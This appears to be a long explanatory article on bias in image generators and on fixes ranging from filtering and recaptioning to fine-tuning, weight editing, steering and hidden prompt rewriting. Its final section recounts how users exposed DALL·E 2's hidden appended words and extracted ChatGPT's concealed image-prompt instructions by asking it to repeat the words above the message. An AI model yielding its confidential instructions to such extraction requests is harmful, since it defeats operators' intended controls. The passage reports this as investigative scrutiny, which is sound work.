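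The filter also changed which words appear together. It kept "technology" and "career" more often in captions that mentioned men, and "queen" and "girl" more often in captions that mentioned women. A filter can therefore strengthen a stereotype even if it keeps equal shares of men and women.

Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that CLIP penalises anyone's identity, since pictures of some groups may come from websites with better alt-text. Either way, a generator trains on the data that remains after filtering. The study examined only the data, so it can't show how much the filter changes a generator's pictures.

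### Reweighting what the filter leaves

If a filter removes too many pictures of one group, the developer can give the remaining ones more weight in training. Suppose a collection contains 40 pictures of women and 60 of men, and a filter keeps 80% of the women and 90% of the men. That leaves 32 women and 54 men, so the female share falls from 40% to about 37%. Dividing 1 by the fraction kept in each group gives weights of 1.25 for the women and about 1.11 for the men. During training, the software multiplies the error on each picture by its weight, so the 32 women count as 40 and the 54 men as 60.

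This calculation requires a label for every person, and gender is only one of the things a filter can skew. OpenAI avoided labels by training a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture $x$ is then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Kinds of picture that the filter often removed get higher weights. In the example above, a classifier based only on gender would produce weights of about 1.08 and 0.96. These have the same ratio as 1.25 and 1.11, and only the ratio affects the mix. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of recognising the broad categories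 that the filter had reduced.

The weights reduced the drops of 14% and 6% to changes of about 1%. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered copy of GLIDE using the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered copy on the prompts that had exposed the problem.

Reweighting only undoes the filter's effect. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women for "a ceo", and a perfect correction would restore that skew. Reweighting also can't recover kinds of pictures that the filter removed completely. If no photos of women at the beach are left, giving more weight to photos of women in offices will restore the number of women but won't bring back the beach photos.

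### Rewriting the captions

Recaptioning replaces the text paired with each picture. For DALL·E 3, Betker and colleagues trained a captioner, a language model that predicts a caption word by word from CLIP's summary of the picture. At first it left out details, as web captions do. They trained one version further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and another on captions that also covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. They then used both versions to recaption the whole dataset.

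To measure the benefit of machine-written captions, OpenAI trained otherwise identical image generators on the original captions, on a mix with 95% short machine-written captions, and on a mix with 95% long ones. By CLIP score, the models trained on the mixes did slightly better on human-written captions and markedly better on detailed descriptions. A version of GPT-4 judged that DALL·E 3 correctly drew 70.4% of the short prompts in DrawBench, a set of difficult requests, compared with 49.0% for DALL·E 2. DALL·E 3 had many other improvements, so better captions don't explain the whole difference. These experiments didn't measure who appeared in the pictures.

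Adapting a captioner can take few resources. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) used just 100 handwritten captions. Running the captioner on every picture takes more, especially if the developer wants several captions for each. *i1* (2026), a fully open recipe for training an image generator, uses five per picture.

Machine-written captions lose information that isn't visible. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) shows a photo whose web caption, "Blood Donor Cats", was replaced by a captioning model with a description of a cat with a white nose looking up. Similarly, a model could caption an engineer at a desk as "a person using a computer". If it used "engineer" only for people in hard hats, recaptioning would narrow the range of images the generator produces for that word.

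Some developers therefore keep part of the web text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software scores how well each web caption matches its picture. If the match is moderate, the captioner receives both the picture and the old caption so that it can keep names and other specific details, but it may also keep the old caption's stereotypes.

#### When every caption names a gender

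In the earlier example of uneven labelling, women were 17.6% of all mechanics but only 9% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. A captioner that mentioned gender at the same rate for men and women would raise the second figure to 17.6%. If the generator followed its captions exactly, recaptioning could almost double the share of women it drew for "a mechanic", but couldn't raise it above 17.6%, the share of women among mechanics in the training pictures.

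This works only if some captions leave gender out. If they all said "male mechanic" or "female mechanic", the prompt "a mechanic" would be unlike any caption in the training data, and the data wouldn't determine what the model drew. Betker and colleagues warn that a captioner's habits can be hard to detect and can become biases of the image generator, although their examples are about things like punctuation and length. To counter this, they mixed in human-written captions, which would also bring back some of the uneven labelling of gender.

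Even if a captioning model never mentioned gender, its captions could still imply it. As Seshadri and colleagues point out, descriptions of clothes and activities can do this, and detailed captions have more room for such clues.

#### When the captioner guesses

One picture in LAION shows a lone figure on a cliff above a fjord. Its web caption includes the words "Alone Girl Wallpapers", which may just be the name of a website. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) used three models to caption the picture. The smallest, a version of LLaVA, produced "Man on a cliff", a larger LLaVA produced "Person", and the largest, InternVL2, produced "A lone figure".

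Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested such guesses systematically. They generated pictures of workers whose faces were hidden or missing, usually 60 for each of 15 occupations, and had a person discard any with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe what the worker was doing, two Qwen models and one InternVL model almost always avoided mentioning gender. LLaVA described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men, although 86.4% of US cleaners are women.

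The researchers then asked all four models to choose between male and female. The models labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of hairdressers in the US are female. A captioner instructed to state everyone's gender could therefore label many masked or distant figures in the training data as men, so developers should let it write "person" instead.

*Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that errors in training captions hurt prompt following more than omissions do. The study didn't examine gender, but if the result carries over, captions that misstate a person's gender hurt prompt following more than captions that leave it out.

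In *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) trained a captioner to give male and female words equal probability when the evidence of gender was hidden, and to clearly favor one or the other when it was visible. The captioner made fewer gender errors than earlier models.

Captioners that rewrite old text may also add gender that the text didn't specify. *ProText* (2026) found that language models added "she" to texts about nurses and "he" to texts about doctors when the originals gave no gender. Captioners may do better because they also process the picture. Anyone who checks a captioner should measure how often it names gender for men and for women, and how often it gets each wrong, as *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) does.

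#### What recaptioning did to the defaults

Brack and colleagues tested whether captions affect a generator's gender balance. They continued training several copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million pictures in the same order, changing only the captions. Each copy then generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations, and software labelled the gender of the people in them.

Averaged over the occupations, men were about 68% of the people in the training pictures. The two copies of the model trained on machine-written captions, one on long captions and the other on captions of random length, generated about 70% men. The copy trained on the original LAION captions, which mention men less often, generated about 62%. All three generated a higher share of men than the model they started from.

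The experiment shows that captions can change a model's gender balance even if the pictures stay the same. But the more accurate captions produced more men, apparently because the model learned to match a male-dominated set of pictures more closely. This doesn't fit the mechanic example, in which captions that single out women leave the plain job title more male. This may be because the LAION captions were so noisy that the copy trained on them learned less and stayed closer to the original model.

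The results for individual occupations were also hard to predict. According to the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, the gender mix in the output roughly followed the training pictures for bakers, electrical engineers and taxi drivers. But men made up under 30% of the psychologists in the training pictures and around 80% of those generated. Psychologists were rare in the data, which may be why the new training had so little influence. Brack and colleagues conclude that a developer can't easily control the output just by changing the mix of pictures or captions.

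Given short prompts such as "fog rolling into New York City", the copy trained on long captions drew less varied pictures than the copy trained on LAION captions, because it tended to fill in missing details with the most generic choice. Captions of random length reduced the problem. The researchers measured visual variety in general, not variety among people, but short prompts are also the most likely to leave gender and race open.

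Despite its new captions, DALL·E 3 by default drew people who were mostly white, young and female in OpenAI's early trial. OpenAI's later test found mostly men, so the direction of the gender skew evidently depended on the requests. Recaptioning clearly helps models follow prompts, but it has not been shown to reduce bias, and it increased the male skew in the one controlled comparison discussed here.

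### Rebalancing the pictures

If accurate captions make a model follow its training pictures more closely, the mix of people in those pictures matters more. The simplest way to change that mix is resampling, or showing the model some pictures more often than others. The developer first needs labels describing the people in each picture. Girrbach and colleagues have produced such labels for LAION-400M but share them only on request.

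In Seshadri and colleagues' data, women were 20.6% of the people in pictures of engineers. To reach equal shares, developers would have to train the model on each picture of a woman almost four times as often as each picture of a man. Removing enough pictures of men to balance the data would instead discard 59% of the pictures.

Repeating pictures adds no new information. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted pictures a weighted set is worth with the formula

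$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of picture $i$. For 1,000 engineers with these weights, the result is about 654. Repetition can also make a model reproduce its training pictures. When OpenAI looked for pictures that its early models had copied, every one had many near-duplicates in the data. Almost all were simple graphics, so the risk for photographs is less certain, but a model that sees the same few female engineers again and again might learn their particular faces.

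Resampling also has to account for the captions. In Seshadri and colleagues' opening example, women were 25% of the engineers overall but only 10% of those whose captions gave no gender. Counting every woman three times would raise the overall share to 50%, but the share among captions without a gender would reach only 25%, with 30 women to 90 men. A model that reproduced that share would still draw mostly men for "an engineer". The developer would have to balance that group of captions separately, or recaption the pictures evenly first.

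#### Adding licensed or synthetic pictures

Adding new photographs avoids the problems of repeating existing ones. In a collection of 10,000 pictures of engineers, 20.6% of them women, equal shares would require 5,880 more pictures of women for that occupation alone. Stock-photo agencies could supply them, but their pictures may all have the same polished look. In Hong and colleagues' study, stock-photo sites also had the highest pass rate of any type of website under CLIP filtering, so CLIP-filtered collections already over-represent them.

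A developer can generate the missing pictures instead, but a biased generator is least reliable at drawing exactly those pictures, as Qwen-Image's failure to draw a woman mover showed. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested pictures from recent generators as training data for image classifiers and found that individual pictures were realistic, but as a group they covered too narrow a range or differed too much from real ones. Using detailed captions from real pictures as prompts improved the coverage significantly. A developer adding synthetic pictures of female engineers would therefore do better to describe varied real scenes in the prompts than to generate "a female engineer" thousands of times.

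#### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same engineer at the same desk, shown once as a man and once as a woman. One picture is made from the other with editing software. If every picture in a collection has such a partner, each desk, tool, pose and type of lighting appears equally often with men and women, so none of them is associated with gender. Resampling the collection to balance only the numbers of men and women can't guarantee this.

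When a pair of training images shows a male and a female engineer, both captions should say just "engineer". If they say "male engineer" and "female engineer", the model will learn what to draw for those phrases and much less about what to draw for "engineer" alone.

Edits that change a pictured man into a woman need checking, because the software may also make her younger or replace her drill with a clipboard, which puts a stereotype back into the data. Someone also has to decide which features, such as hair and clothes, should change with gender. Keeping the man's haircut and clothes makes the comparison stricter, but viewers and labelling software may not recognise the result as a woman.

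### What equal numbers leave unchanged

Suppose a developer balances 100 pictures of doctors by gender and by race:

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Women | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The gender and race totals are both even, yet Black men and white women are rare. A model could learn from these pictures that male doctors are white and female doctors are Black. To prevent this, the developer has to balance the combinations. Two genders, the seven racial groups that Girrbach and colleagues used and four age bands make 56 combinations for each occupation. Many will contain few pictures or none, and reweighting cannot add pictures to an empty one. Many people in LAION-400M also have no race label.

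Rebalancing the data on one attribute can worsen the imbalance in another. If most of the available images of female engineers show young women, tripling the weight of those images lowers the average age of engineers in the training data.

Including equal numbers of pictures of men and women also wouldn't remove differences in what they are shown doing. *Strike a POSE* (2026) found that image generators tend to show a man doing the job and a woman posing, even when the prompt specifies the gender. To correct this, the developer would have to label activities too, or use counterfactual pairs that show a woman doing the man's task.

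### The cost of testing a repair

The cleanest way to test any of these fixes is to train two models from scratch that differ only in their data. Few outsiders can afford to do this at full scale. In Betker and colleagues' caption experiments, each model processed about a billion training examples, counting repeats.

Brack and colleagues made their experiment affordable by starting from Stable Diffusion, a public model, and training each copy on about 4 million examples, less than half a percent of the number used to train the original. They argue that small experiments like this predict how larger models behave. But their copies inherited Stable Diffusion's associations, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn from the new captions alone.

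Better tests are becoming easier to run. *Stretching Each Dollar* describes training a model from scratch on a very small budget, and the *i1* recipe is open. The project page for *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* provides more than 39 million captions for the study's million pictures, so other researchers can compare captioning methods without rewriting the captions.

Large developers could run such comparisons on their own models. OpenAI ran one for its filters in 2022, but its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports none. Most outside researchers work with finished models instead, for example by tuning one on a small, balanced dataset.

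## Fine-tuning and editing a trained model

A developer who has a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can change its defaults without training a new model. Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their commercial image models, so only they can repair those models this way.

Most studies of these repairs aim for equal numbers of men and women, and their results convert to a single scale. For each occupation, the gender bias is

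$$b = \lvert p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}} \rvert$$

where $p_{\text{men}}$ and $p_{\text{women}}$ are the shares of men and women in the pictures. An even split gives 0 and a single gender gives 1. A value of 0.67 means about five people of one gender for every one of the other. Researchers then average $b$ over the occupations they test.

### Further training on balanced pictures

The most direct fix is to continue ordinary training on a small set of pictures that show the desired mix of people. The captions should use "engineer" rather than "female engineer", for the same reason as in the original training data.

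Developers often do this with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 768-by-768 matrix and an adapter of rank 50, $B$ and $A$ together contain 76,800 numbers, about 13% of the 589,824 in $W$. This saves memory during training. The developer can also store the adapter in a separate file and remove it to get the original model back, which makes before-and-after tests easy.

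Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, cite earlier work that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on balanced synthetic pictures, but object that such retraining takes a lot of computing and adapts poorly to new tasks. A little further training may also fail to override a default, as with the mostly male psychologists in Brack and colleagues' caption experiment. A small balanced set probably works best for a tool with few subjects, such as one that illustrates hospital leaflets, if the developer has enough good pictures of each subject.

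### Matching a target distribution

Ordinary fine-tuning never checks who appears in the pictures the model generates. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, built that check into the training. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a librarian, a person".
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face looks like a man's or a woman's.
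3. The software assigns each picture a target gender, so that the batch fits the target distribution with the least total change.
4. The software measures how far the classifier's estimates are from the assigned genders and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

Suppose a batch of ten pictures shows eight men and two women, and the target is five of each, so three of the men have to become women. For the eight men, the classifier's probabilities of "man" are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The method picks the assignment with the smallest total distance between the classifier's two probabilities for each picture and complete certainty about the assigned gender. Assigning "woman" instead of "man" to a picture with probability $p$ adds $\sqrt{2}\,(2p - 1)$ to the total, which is 1.39 for the picture at 0.99 but only 0.42 for the one at 0.65. The smallest total therefore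 comes from reassigning the pictures at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and the other seven keep their gender.

A fair model would often draw four or six women in ten pictures, so Shen and colleagues don't demand exactly five. They average the assignments over many random sets of targets, which for equal shares amounts to tossing a coin ten times to decide how many women the batch needs. The picture at 0.65 becomes a woman whenever the batch needs at least three, which happens 95% of the time. The figure is 83% for the picture at 0.75 and 62% for the one at 0.85. In the gender experiment, the software ignored any target with a confidence below 80%. This batch would therefore push two of the three men towards becoming women and leave the third alone. The loss is

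$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, c_i \ge 0.8} \log h_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $y_i$ is the gender assigned to picture $x_i$, $c_i$ is the confidence in that target, and $h_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for it.

Two further loss terms protect the rest of the image. One penalises differences from the image the original model generated from the same starting noise, and this penalty is weaker for images that have to change. The other penalises unrealistic faces.

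Adjusting the model is difficult because it produces each picture by using the same network about 20 times in succession. When researchers traced a test error back through all of these uses exactly, the corrections were so erratic that the error hadn't fallen after 1,000 training steps. Treating each use as independent of the others solved the problem.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an adapter on its text encoder. They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Gender bias fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, stayed at 0.39. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would have a gender bias score of about 0.10 by chance.

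A separate run for race reduced the average gap between groups from 0.42 to 0.12, on a measure that can't exceed 0.5 with four groups. One of the four groups combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people because the classifiers couldn't reliably tell them apart, so "equal shares" means 25% for all three together.

The training took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. A much smaller change, tuning only five artificial words placed before the prompt, worked nearly as well and reduced gender bias to 0.24. Tuning the image network instead of the text encoder reduced it to 0.22, but sometimes spoiled the skin texture and produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and a person saw as the other. People therefore need to check the results when a model is tuned against a classifier.

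Fine-tuning can also target unequal shares. Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% older people, defined as roughly 40 and over, while balancing gender and race. Older people made up 20.2% of the people in the original model's images. Balancing gender and race alone lowered the figure to 14.7%, and adding the age target raised it to 24.8%.

The method suits developers who have a numerical target, many occupations to cover and a few days of computing time. The results show that the approach can work, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so how well it would work on a current model is unclear.

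### Preference tuning

Preference tuning fine-tunes a generator to produce pictures that a reward model scores more highly. Unlike distribution matching, it usually scores each picture separately, so the scores do not favour a varied set.

In the idealised case, the tuned model draws picture $x$ with probability

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p(x)$ is the original probability, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how closely the tuned model has to stay to the original. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and the reward model scores pictures of men higher by an amount equal to $\beta$. The tuned model would draw 73% men. If the difference were twice as large, it would draw 88%.

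In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced this process in video generation. They found that human choices between pictures in two collections, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, strongly favoured images of white people. Reward models trained on these choices showed the same preferences more strongly. They then tuned a video generator with these reward models and compared its clips before and after, using prompts such as a person baking cookies. The gender balance shifted towards whichever gender each reward model scored higher. The tuned model also kept a person's apparent gender and ethnicity steadier from frame to frame, which improved the videos but made biased portrayals more persistent.

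Preference tuning can also reduce bias. Cai and colleagues built preference data with a deliberately chosen mix of people, and report that reward models trained on it could steer generated videos towards a more even mix. The reward models score single images, so the approach might also work for image generators, but these experiments didn't test that.

Reversing a biased reward does not fix the bias. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to lower the scores from HPS and ImageReward instead of raising them, more of the Black, Latino and Asian people in the images kept their apparent race, but some people from other groups came to look Black. Developers who tune a model for quality should measure the share of each group before and after, even if they don't intend to change it.

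### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Direct editing calculates new weights for a few layers instead of training them further. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, the text affects the picture through cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, one matrix turns a word's vector $c$ into a key, which helps determine where in the picture the word applies. Another matrix turns $c$ into a value, which carries what the word contributes to the picture.

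Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum covers the concepts to edit, $E$, and pulls the output for each towards a new value $v_i^{*}$. The second covers the concepts to preserve, $P$, and penalises any change in their output. To make "doctor" less male, the developer can set the new value to the output for "doctor" plus a small amount of the output for "female".

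This is a least-squares problem, so the best matrix follows from a formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^{*} c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

A single edit takes less than a minute, but related words have similar vectors, so an edit to one can affect the other. If "doctor" and "teacher" had identical vectors, and the developer edited one and preserved the other, the outputs for both would be halfway between the old one and the new one. TIME, an earlier method, limited the total change to the matrix but had no list of concepts to preserve, so editing "doctor" could also change "teacher".

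The formula also does not determine how much "female" to add, so Gandikota and colleagues generate test pictures, use CLIP to count the men and women, adjust the amounts and solve again. Once an occupation is within five percentage points of its target, they move it to the preserve list. The test pictures make the whole repair slower than a single edit.

On 35 occupations in Stable Diffusion, the closed-form editing method reduced gender bias from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME. Bias fell from 0.99 to 0.10 for sheriffs and from 0.86 to 0.07 for librarians. But these were the occupations the researchers had edited. When Shen and colleagues applied the same method to 37 occupations and then tested 50 others with a different prompt, bias fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. The two tests labelled gender differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Closed-form editing is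 worth trying for a known list of occupations in an older model, but much less so for unpredictable prompts.

Whether an edit works also depends on how the model is built. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the method works on any model whose cross-attention uses such matrices. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev don't have separate cross-attention layers. They process the text and the emerging picture together, and each can change the other at every layer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *FairFlow* (2026) that edits designed for separate cross-attention layers don't carry over to this design. When they retested BiasNeuron, a different method that updates bias-related parts of the network, it barely affected gender bias in Stable Diffusion 3.

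### Steering during generation

Steering adjusts the model's calculations during image generation without changing its weights. The developer can change the target mix of people in the images without more training, for example by steering a different share of the images towards women.

Fair Diffusion, published by Friedrich and colleagues in 2023, checks whether a prompt contains an occupation from a list. If it does, the method randomly picks a group and steers the picture with extra instructions that contrast opposites such as "male" and "female". It can't help with occupations missing from the list.

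Other methods adjust the numbers that represent the prompt. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) do this repeatedly while the image is being generated, and show results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. *FairImagen* (2025) moves these numbers towards a neutral representation. In Chen and colleagues' retest, it reduced gender bias from 0.92 to 0.76 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.89 to 0.83 in Stable Diffusion 3. Dai and colleagues' steering of Qwen-Image, described earlier, helped much more when the method was given the stereotype in advance.

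Wu and colleagues looked for gender inside the text encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the encoder's numbers as a much longer list with only a few active entries. This makes separate features easier to isolate. They trained it on about 257,000 short biographies covering 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average list for women from the average list for men and used the difference to shift new prompts away from the stereotype. For occupations outside the 28, they used a weighted blend of the known differences.

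The reduction in bias has been described as substantial, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the share of the more common gender, averaged over 83 occupations, fell only from 85.2% to 83.5%. In Stable Diffusion XL the share fell by over 6%, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25.

#### Finding the layers that matter

Chen and colleagues designed their method, FairFlow, for the newer models. To find where gender and race enter a picture, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race. They then repeated the first run with one layer's image features copied from the second. If the result looked more like the second picture, that layer evidently carried information about the attribute. The effect was concentrated in four layers of FLUX.1-dev and six of Stable Diffusion 3.

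For each of these layers $l$ and each attribute, they trained a steering vector $c_l$ that moves the features from one group towards another. During generation, the software adds it to the layer's image features $h_l$:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \alpha\, c_l$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The software then rescales the result to its original length, which helps protect image quality. It does this only in the first 30% of generation, when the broad content of the picture takes shape.

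The researchers used 30 occupations to find the layers and train the vectors, and tested the method on 100 others. The choice of layers mattered, but less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In Stable Diffusion 3, steering randomly chosen layers improved gender balance about two-thirds as much as steering the selected layers did. Training the vectors mattered more. When the researchers instead used the difference between the two runs' features as the vector, gender balance didn't improve.

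### Results on unseen occupations

The table shows gender bias for occupations that, at least for the most part, were not used to build the repair. The fourth column gives the average bias a model would show if it chose each person's gender by coin toss and made the same number of pictures per prompt.

| Method | Model | Gender bias, before and after | Coin toss | Change in CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
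| Distribution matching | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.10 | none |
| Closed-form editing | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.10 | −3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.70 → 0.67 | 0.25 | none |
| Fair Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.89 → 0.35 | 0.31 | −18% |
| Fair Diffusion | FLUX.1-dev | 0.92 → 0.76 | 0.31 | −4% |
| FairFlow | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.89 → 0.40 | 0.31 | −2% |
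| FairFlow | FLUX.1-dev | 0.92 → 0.40 | 0.31 | −1% |

The studies used different prompts and gender classifiers, so small differences between rows mean little. Chen and colleagues generated only six pictures per prompt and appear to have averaged over prompts. If so, FairFlow's 0.40 is closer to an even split than it looks.

In Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion balanced gender slightly better than FairFlow, but it lowered MUSIQ, a standard image-quality score, from 0.749 to 0.484, while FairFlow lowered it to 0.739. It also added six seconds to the generation time, while FairFlow added less than a tenth of a second. Of the methods here, FairFlow has the best evidence on models with the newer layout. However, both of its test models date from 2024, and newer ones such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image also contain a language model that can introduce bias.

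Unseen wording is a harder test than unseen occupations. Shen and colleagues tried 40 prompts taken from web captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Their model tuned for both gender and race had a gender bias of 0.32 on these prompts, twice its 0.16 on the standard ones. Tuning reduced racial bias only from 0.39 to 0.30. The effect varied widely by prompt. Gender bias fell from 0.84 to 0.03 for a chef leaning on a table but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for a flamenco dancer. Chen and colleagues report that FairFlow still improved the balance in 50 detailed scenes. Developers should also test prompts with settings unrelated to the job, since Kolli and colleagues found that gender defaults persist there.

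### Several people and combined attributes

Shen and colleagues trained their debiasing method on images of single faces, but it also reduced bias in pictures of groups. Measured across all faces, gender bias fell from 0.43 to 0.18 in pictures of two people and from 0.42 to 0.16 in pictures of three. Racial bias also fell by more than half.

Correcting a model for one attribute can skew another, so combined attributes need their own target. Gandikota and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew 48% men for "a black person" but 96% men for "a native american person", so adding more Native Americans to the pictures of an occupation would also tend to add men. When Shen and colleagues tuned their model for race alone, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74. With a joint target for gender and race, it fell to 0.16, and racial bias fell to 0.09. *MIST* (2024) instead edits cross-attention only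 through the end-of-prompt token, which summarises the whole prompt, so that edits for several attributes interfere less with other concepts.

Steering for gender and race together lowers image quality more than steering for one attribute. In Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow raised the balance across combined groups from 0.16 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 means equal shares, but the MUSIQ image-quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.670. Stronger steering reduced the balance to 0.34 and the MUSIQ score to 0.551.

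### Prompts that should not change

A method that corrects gender bias in images of "a plumber" should not affect images of "a woman who works as a plumber." Wu and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated a gender. One older method, which removes gender-related directions from the numerical representation of the prompt, made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a man for 99.6% of the prompts that asked for a woman. Their own method reduced such errors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.84% to 0.06%, but introduced a few in Stable Diffusion XL, which had made none. *LightFair* also compares methods on whether they change some images of men into images of women while leaving the other images of men unchanged.

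Shen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 19 prompts written by users, most of them unrelated to occupations. When asked for a painting of a woman, the model still drew women. More of them were Asian than before, but the share of Black or Indian women did not increase similarly. Some pictures looked less smooth or natural, and the rapper Snoop Dogg became harder to recognise. These observations are one author's impressions of a small sample.

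For FairFlow, Chen and colleagues generated pictures from 200 ordinary photo captions and combined measures of caption match (CLIP) and image quality (MUSIQ) into a single score. The steered models kept between 94% and nearly 100% of the original models' score. But a picture can do well on both measures while showing a person of the wrong gender or race, so the test doesn't establish whether steering would change the gender or race of the Founding Fathers. Chen and colleagues suggest that providers could adjust the strength of steering for prompts that depend on facts, but they don't test how a system would recognise such prompts.

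## Changing the prompt before the image is drawn

A developer can change what a model draws without altering its weights by adding a few words to the user's prompt. If a program changes half of all requests for "a firefighter" to "a female firefighter", about half of the pictures will show women, provided the model follows its prompts. This is the easiest fix because it needs no training, and a developer can add or remove it in an afternoon. Users also notice it more than any other fix, because the added words can contradict what they meant.

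### Hidden words in DALL·E 2

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. OpenAI didn't publish the two rates behind that ratio, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also didn't explain how the technique worked.

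The same day, a user named Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian", according to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022). He concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got a similar result with "a person holding a sign that says", which produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to a New Scientist report in the AI Incident Database.

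Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. The default stayed in the model's weights, and they argue that hiding it mainly served the product's commercial launch. They are right that this kind of fix works only while the extra words are being added. But it did produce better pictures for someone who wanted a varied set of firefighters.

### From DALL·E 3 to current products

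In October 2023, ChatGPT began rewriting users' requests for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI also used this step to make the people in the images more diverse. After an early trial produced mostly images of young, white women, the company changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it would vary its descriptions of people when the user hadn't described them.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why each person in a prompt may need a description. The prompt was for a female violinist, with no ethnicity specified, next to a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the model tended to make the violinist Asian as well. Describing him as African didn't affect her in the same way.

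OpenAI also tried having a second language model revise ChatGPT's prompts. It scored each combination on how well the prompts followed its guidelines:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second model | GPT-4 revises | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine several tasks and are only meaningful relative to each other. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, giving up about four-fifths of the measured improvement, because a second model would have made the product slower and more complex. Early versions of the rewriting also introduced new mistakes, such as adding people to scenes that had none and giving human characteristics to nonhuman things.

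Derek Leben uncovered the instructions in December 2023 by asking ChatGPT to repeat all the words above his message. Conitzer and Leben published part of the reply on an Oxford University blog about AI ethics. One rule required ChatGPT to specify a descent and a gender for every person, and to give all possible descents "EQUAL probability". The rule's six example descents included both "Caucasian" and "White" but no East Asian group, so following the list literally would make a third of the people white.

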